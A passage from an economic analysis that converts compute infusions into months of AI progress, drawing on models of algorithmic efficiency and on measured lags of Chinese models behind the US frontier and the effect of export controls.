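An analyst who measures k on the recipe a developer actually uses has therefore already counted the benefit of a steeper line. The estimate that adds up growth in inputs has not. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, the frontier's effective compute grows 17.5-fold, and a 10× infusion is worth 12 × ln(10) / ln(17.5) = 9.7 months. But if part of the 3.5× came from running known algorithms at larger scale, an infusion brings that part with it. Let s be the share of efficiency growth, in logarithms, that came from scale. Then

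months = 12 × [ln(m) / ln(5)] × [ln(5) + s × ln(3.5)] / ln(17.5)

Gundlach and colleagues' totals suggest a rough value for s. The natural logarithm of 3,360 is 8.1. The gain available at 10^16 FLOP accounts for ln(20) = 3.0 of that, or 37%, and the other 63% came with greater scale.

| Share of efficiency growth due to scale | 3× infusion, months | 10× infusion, months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 9.7 |
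| 63% | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| All | 8.2 | 17.2 |

Changing the difference in exponents by 25% changes the 14.4-month value only to 13.5 or 15.0 months. The larger doubt is whether a share from 2012 to 2023 still applies. A value of 14.4 months requires k/g to be 0.52 years. With g at 0.55, k would have to be 0.29, while the steepest Llama family has a slope of 0.20.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that the move from LSTMs to Transformers is over. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters by imagining a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency rises about 1.6-fold a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers. A developer that already uses Transformers therefore gets no further efficiency gain from having abandoned LSTMs. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much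 growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do.

### Algorithms that wait for compute

A restricted developer may still have a hidden gain to collect if it knows of algorithms that pay only at a scale it can't reach. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of this in an appendix. Let T be training compute, A the quality of the algorithms a developer knows, and E its effective compute. The usual model is

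E = A × T

and the alternative is

E = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them.

If a developer has T = 100 and knows algorithms of quality A = 1,000, in the model's arbitrary units, a 10× infusion raises E from 100,000 to 1,000,000 in the usual model, a tenfold increase. In the alternative, E rises from 100 × 100 = 10,000 to 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000, a hundredfold increase. One factor of ten comes from the added chips, and the other comes from the better algorithms they allow the developer to use.

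To convert this into months, we assume that the frontier has more than enough compute for its algorithms and that its effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year.

| Algorithms known, when T = 100 | Rise in E from 3× | Months | Rise in E from 10× | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 100 | 3× | 4.6 | 10× | 9.7 |
| A = 200 | 6× | 7.5 | 20× | 12.6 |
| A = 1,000 | 9× | 9.2 | 100× | 19.3 |

The bonus is largest for a developer with a big stock of unused algorithms, and it can at most double the value of an infusion. Once the stock runs out, further chips bring only the ordinary return. A developer with A at 200 uses up its stock by the time it has doubled its compute.

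In the alternative model, better algorithms don't help the restricted developer without more chips. Raising A from 1,000 to 3,500, a year of progress at the assumed rate, leaves E at 10,000. Forethought similarly concludes that if most algorithmic improvements need scale, capping the size of training runs works better than people have assumed, and attempts to hold back algorithms will mostly fail if compute keeps growing. For example, even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

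No real algorithm switches on as sharply as the min function implies. RL might come closest, because a model that rarely succeeds gets little feedback. Forethought thinks RL gains probably depend strongly on scale, although it finds no conclusive evidence.

### Why so many algorithms favour large scale

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, but suggest a reason this pattern might not last. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their employers kept buying more compute, which left little reason to look for methods that made the best use of a small, fixed budget. Economists call it directed technical change when research goes where the rewards are.

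If that is right, a developer that has been short of chips for years may differ from the one in the worked example. It would have searched for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. It would have fewer unused large-scale algorithms, so an infusion would add less capability. Before the infusion, it would also have been less far behind than its compute suggested.

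If algorithms naturally favour scale, a restricted developer's efficiency at a fixed size of training run should improve slowly however hard it tries. If researchers have merely focused on large scale because that was where the funding was, its efficiency should improve faster than that of rich laboratories' small models. The record from 2012 to 2023 doesn't show which explanation is right, because compute and research effort both grew throughout.

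### When extra compute also pays for research

So far, the infusion has gone into training models with algorithms that someone has already discovered. Developers also use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, X is the compute used for experiments and c is a constant. λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder it gets to find each further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, c × X^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as X^λ, so in the long run

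A is proportional to X^(λ/β)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, then λ/β = ln(3.5) / ln(5) = 0.78. A developer that gets ten times the compute, for both training and experiments, gains in two stages:

1. Its next training run has ten times the compute with the same algorithms. That is worth 9.7 months.
2. Its researchers run ten times as many experiments, or larger ones. Efficiency eventually rises to 10^0.78, or 6.0, times what it would otherwise have been. Effective compute is then 60 times as high, which is worth 12 × ln(60) / ln(17.5) = 17.2 months.

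For a 3× infusion, the two figures are 4.6 and 8.2 months.

The tenfold advantage has to last. After the infusion, the developer's compute must keep growing fivefold a year from its new, higher level.

In this model all progress comes from compute, either directly or through research, so in the long run a lasting 10× infusion is worth exactly the time frontier compute takes to grow tenfold: 12 × ln(10) / ln(5) = 17.2 months. Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5× estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress has a 95% confidence interval of 1.9× to 37×. Across that range, the immediate value of a 10× infusion falls from 12.1 months to 5.3, but the long-run value doesn't change.

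The last row of the earlier table on scale also gives 17.2 months, since compute is responsible for all the progress there too. An analyst can't add the two effects together, because efficiency growth that came from running old algorithms at larger scale did not come from new discoveries.

### How long the research takes

Whitfill and colleagues say that efficiency approaches its long-run path with a half-life of months. The exact speed depends on λ itself and not only on λ/β. Solving the equation for a developer whose compute jumps by m and then keeps growing fivefold a year gives

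efficiency gain after t years = [m^λ − (m^λ − 1) × 5^(−λt)]^(1/β)

To take two illustrative values, if λ is 1, doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of discovery at a given level of efficiency. If λ is 0.5, doubling that rate takes four times as many experiments.

| Time after a 10× infusion | Total value if λ = 1, months | Total value if λ = 0.5, months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9.7 | 9.7 |
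| 6 months | 15.5 | 13.2 |
| 1 year | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| 2 years | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Long run | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The equation assumes that a developer can use a discovery immediately. In practice, the developer has to train and release a model first, so the gains would arrive later than the table shows.

The algorithmic gains from a temporary infusion outlast the extra chips, but not for long. If λ is 1 and the developer loses the chips after a year, its algorithms are still twice as efficient one year after the loss as they would have been without the infusion, and 1.2 times as efficient after two years. The gains fade because the developer's ordinary research would soon have found most of the same improvements.

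### Whether chips or researchers limit discovery

The figure of 17.2 months is based on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits research. A developer with ten times the chips but the same researchers may run out of good experiments to try. Whitfill and colleagues give a second version of their model in which research depends on both compute and labour, and cite an estimate that labour has about two-thirds of the weight at OpenAI. They put OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6-fold a year.

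With those numbers, total research input grows by 5^0.33 × 1.6^0.67, or 2.3-fold, a year. To produce the same 3.5-fold growth in efficiency, λ/β now has to be 1.48, but the exponent on compute is only a third of that. A 10× infusion then raises efficiency 3.1-fold in the long run instead of 6.0-fold, and its total value is 14.4 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite faster staff growth at frontier laboratories, two- to threefold a year. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year, more of the efficiency growth is attributed to staff, and the infusion's value falls to 13.1 months.

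Developers now also use compute as labour, by running AI agents as researchers. The evidence so far suggests limited returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

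The division of compute between training and experiments raises a separate doubt about the model. If λ/β is 0.78, a developer that cares about the long run should put 1 / 1.78, or 56%, of its research and training compute into training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI put only about 10% into final training runs in 2024. The model implies that a developer starting from that split should put about 61% of the compute added by a 10× infusion into training. Its training compute would grow 56-fold and its experiment compute 4.9-fold, and the infusion would be worth about 22 months in the long run. Keeping the old split gives 17.2 months, so about 5 of the 22 months would come from correcting the split rather than from the new chips.

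Companies spending billions of dollars probably aren't making such a large mistake. Experiments may be worth more than they are in the model, perhaps because a very large run is too risky without many smaller trials. Some of the compute counted as experimental also goes to other work, such as generating training data. The 17.2-month figure is free of this problem only if the developer keeps its old proportions.

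### Algorithms that a developer gets for free

The long-run figure also assumes that the developer relies on its own discoveries. Developers behind the frontier can often learn from others instead, by reading published research, studying openly released models and hiring people who know how other laboratories work. If an improvement would have reached them anyway, discovering it themselves only gets it to them a little sooner.

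Suppose a share w of a developer's efficiency growth comes from its own experiments, and the rest arrives for free whether or not it receives an infusion. As an approximation, the infusion then brings only that share of the research gain:

months = 12 × ln(m) × [1 + w × (λ/β)] / ln(17.5)

| Share from own research (w) | 3× infusion, months | 10× infusion, months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2 | 17.2 |
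| 50% | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 0% | 4.6 | 9.7 |

A developer that copies everything gets 9.7 months from a 10× infusion, the same as with fixed algorithms. If labour also limits research, the values in the upper rows fall further. With OpenAI's estimated labour share and staff growth, a developer whose own research produces half of its efficiency growth gets 12.0 months.

Free algorithms make the restricted developer better off both before and after the infusion, but they reduce how much the infusion adds. Secrecy has the opposite effect. If frontier companies stop publishing, w rises, and research compute becomes more valuable to everyone who has to rediscover what those companies know.

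Copying also takes some compute, because a developer has to check that a borrowed method works with its own data and model. Small trials may not be enough to detect a gain that appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may even look worse than existing ones until a developer tries them in a bigger run. An infusion of compute could therefore help a developer that makes no discoveries of its own to identify which published methods are worth using.

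## What the lag of compute-poor developers shows

Chinese developers have had much less compute than American ones for years, and several groups measure how many months the best Chinese models trail the frontier. This lag is a rough test of the conversion formula. If a 10× infusion is worth 8.4 months, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute and equally good algorithms should be about 8.4 months behind.

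### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on its capability index from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese score so far and measured how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

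The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, applies a similar statistical method to individual questions. It used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

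In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts now thought the gap could shrink to weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's scale, between the scores of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. A comparison of trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the lag to be at least four months and guessed six.

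| Measurement | Models compared | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, 2023 to 2025 | best Chinese and best American | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | about 8 |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American frontier | 1.2 to 1.6 |

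The newest reports give both short and long lags. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's December model took 93 days to match an American one. But it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, so 93 days does not measure its lag behind the frontier. A week earlier, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

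### Why the measurements differ

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI added tests DeepSeek had not reported, including some whose questions are not public. On a well-known public programming benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

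Kimi K3's lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index has a similar explanation. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, according to scaling01, and doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's index does adjust for difficulty, and Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems.

Kimi K3 is also well behind on cybersecurity tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, which suggests a lag of about five months on this test. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. A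 model can therefore be moderately behind overall and completely lack a particular skill, as one would expect under threshold returns.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day a Chinese developer releases a new model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Epoch AI averages over all days, while the Kimi K3 estimates describe a model that had just come out. American developers also use models internally before anyone else can test them. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

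All these estimates measure how long ago the frontier was at China's present level. China may need longer than that to reach today's frontier. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

Some widely reported figures measure a gap in performance rather than a lag in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's gap with the US at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how performance changes over time.

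The same lag in months can represent different gaps in capability, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a fair substitute for a newer comparison between the countries. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier must have moved faster than usual during those four months.

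### From a lag to a gap in compute

To find the compute gap that a lag implies, we run the formula backwards:

gap in effective compute = e^(G × lag / 12)

The table uses three annual growth rates: the baseline of 26-fold (G = 3.274), 17.5-fold from adding up inputs, and 60-fold from the index's faster pace after April 2024.

| Lag, months | Gap at 17.5× a year | Gap at 26× a year | Gap at 60× a year |
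|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6× | 3.0× | 3.9× |
| 7 | 5.3× | 6.8× | 11× |
| 8 | 6.7× | 8.9× | 15× |
| 14 | 28× | 46× | 120× |

Small errors in the estimated lag produce large errors in the implied compute gap. At 26× a year, each extra month of lag multiplies the gap by 1.3. For the same model, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks implies a gap of 1.7×, and CAISI's implies 8.9×.

The 46× figure is almost certainly too high, because the 14-month lag arose when the frontier was moving more slowly. Before April 2024, effective compute grew only about eightfold a year, so a 14-month lag implies a gap of about 12×. A shorter lag also doesn't prove that China is catching up in compute, because seven months at the old pace and four months at the 60-fold annual pace imply nearly the same gap (3.4× and 3.9×).

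These are gaps in effective compute, which includes algorithms. If Chinese algorithms are as good as American ones, a seven-month lag implies a 6.8× gap in physical compute. If they are also seven months behind, the gap in physical compute is only 5^(7/12), or 2.6×.

### The actual gap in compute

According to *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. AI Frontiers gives a more recent ratio of between 9 and 12 to 1. The gap in chip production is much larger. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a ratio of 25 to 1. This comparison leaves out other chipmakers' output and the foreign chips that Chinese companies own or rent.

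The compute used in training runs is closer to the input the formula requires. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25. For Chinese models, it estimates about 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and about 4.2 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI labels the first three estimates speculative.

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Lag expected at 26× a year, months |
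|---|---|---|
| National stocks, 2024 | 5× | 5.9 |
| National stocks, 2026 | 9× to 12× | 8.1 to 9.1 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | 25× | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4.4× | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16× | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33× | 12.9 |

Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored about 145 on the index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025. Qwen3-Max came out that September, about five months behind, and Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November, about seven months behind. The expected lag for Qwen3-Max is close to five months if it is compared with GPT-5, and more than twice as long if it is compared with Grok 4.

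### What the comparison can test

The national figures fit the log-linear baseline fairly well. A gap of 5× to 12× should produce a lag of about six to nine months, and most measurements on broad sets of tests fall between four and eight months.

The comparison tests the growth rate G and the assumption that better algorithms work like extra chips. But the fit isn't evidence for a straight line over a flattening curve, because both shapes predict the same lag when the two developers follow the same curve.

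The lag of compute-poor developers counts against the highest estimates. If a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute had to discover all its own algorithms, it would be about 17 months behind. If algorithms that help only at large scale contributed a lot, it would be about 14 months behind. Chinese developers' measured lags are much shorter, which suggests that they get many of their algorithms from others and can use them at the scale they have.

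The data on individual models are too scattered to support many further conclusions. Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 147 on the index against GPT-5's 150, so compute doesn't reliably rank even American models. At nearly equal compute, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140, though their confidence intervals overlap. Chinese developers may be good at using compute, or the Chinese model may have had more help from other models.

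### Other reasons the lag could be short

At least four things other than returns to compute affect the lag:

- **Copied outputs.** Chinese developers train partly on answers from American models, which saves them some of the compute and research that produced those answers. Anthropic says they have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect them.
- **Shared algorithms.** AI Futures Project thinks that leaks of algorithms between companies are why the big developers in both countries are within about a year of each other.
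- **Concentration of chips.** A country with fewer chips can match a richer one's largest training run if it gives more of them to a single developer. China hasn't done this so far: AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, against 5% to 10% for OpenAI.
- **Tuning to benchmarks.** A developer can train for the skills that popular tests measure, which shortens the measured lag more than the real one.

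Unrecorded chips also complicate the comparison. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If China's usable compute is larger than estimated, the compute gap is smaller than it appears and the short lag is less surprising.

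### Two readings of a short lag

One reading is that compute matters less than the baseline assumes. If the true compute gap is 10× and the lag is four months, a 10× infusion is worth only four months, and k/g is 0.14 years instead of 0.31. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled a report on Kimi K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts similarly say Chinese companies are catching up with a leaner approach that may give up some performance.

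The other reading is that copying and borrowed algorithms hide the effect of the compute gap. A 10× infusion would then still be worth 8.4 months or more, and Chinese models would fall further behind if they lost the outside help.

Tests on which copying helps least should separate the two. American companies block many answers about hacking, so scaling01 argues that a model trained on their outputs should be weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. The performance of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, fits this argument. It was close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many of the programming benchmarks Z.ai reported, but only level with the older Opus 4.5 in the UK institute's simulated attacks. thezvi also thinks that Kimi K3 is further behind in pretraining than in post-training, as one would expect if compute is the constraint and post-training is easier to imitate.

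This moderately favours the second reading, but Chinese developers may have put less effort into hacking skills for reasons unrelated to compute. The lag also hasn't grown as the compute gap widened. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open models to be four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. More copying or faster progress at the frontier could explain the shorter lag.

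### Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling, close off access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and prevent the copying of American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, because Chinese developers sell cheaper competing models and its own models are among those being copied. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing of the paper was "no coincidence".

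The paper doesn't derive the 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At the baseline, that advantage is worth 12 × ln(11) / 3.274 = 8.8 months, so chips alone would not account for even 12 months.

The rest would have to come from algorithms. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, the lag depends on the share of efficiency growth that Chinese developers would have to discover with their own compute:

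| Share from own research | Lag with an 11× gap, months |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 |
| 25% | 12.0 |
| 50% | 14.0 |
| 100% | 17.9 |

The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the controls also cut off much of what Chinese developers now borrow. Even if they borrowed nothing, a 24-month lead would need a compute gap of 5², or 25×. That is the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, so a gap that large would require China to depend almost entirely on chips it makes itself.

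Faster progress at the frontier would shorten the lead in months. With effective compute growing 60-fold a year, an 11× gap gives a lead of only 7.0 months if algorithms remain shared. Anthropic responds that an advantage in compute compounds, because developers with more of it can run more experiments and use better models to build the next ones. If that feedback is strong, the gap in effective compute would grow and could offset the faster pace.

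AI Futures Project also wants strict chip controls, but its scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028. The scenario assumes that enforcement stays weak and that China gives two-thirds of its chips to one national project, which would then have 10% of the world's compute, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. That 1.5× to 2× gap would amount to only 1.5 to 2.5 months at the baseline. Controls that widen the national gap may therefore achieve little if China responds by pooling its chips.

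### Whether changes in chip supply have changed the lag

A sudden change in supply would be a better test than a long-standing gap, but no shift in the lag can be clearly attributed to a supply change since 2022. The lag was longest in May 2024, after the first export controls, and later shrank while the controls remained. The controls also let many chips through. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly versions with reduced performance, and that Huawei made about 200,000 of its own.

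The most promising episode began in April 2025, when the US government froze sales of the H20, one of those weaker chips. In July, Nvidia announced that it would get licences to resume sales. The Chinese frontier then seemed to stall. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145 in July, and by December no Chinese model had passed o3's 147, while the American frontier had reached 154. CAISI likewise found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1, released in August.

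The freeze was probably too small to explain this. Three months of deliveries at the 2024 rate is about 250,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as an H100, losing them would cut the current stock, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by 9%, which is worth about ten days at the baseline. If the stock was only half as large in 2025, the loss would be worth about three weeks. None of the available measurements could reliably detect a change that small.

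The H200 rule has not provided a test either. Kimi K3 came out before the first licensed deliveries, so those chips can't explain its short lag. By the formula, Nvidia's reported sales since then amount to only about three days of progress.
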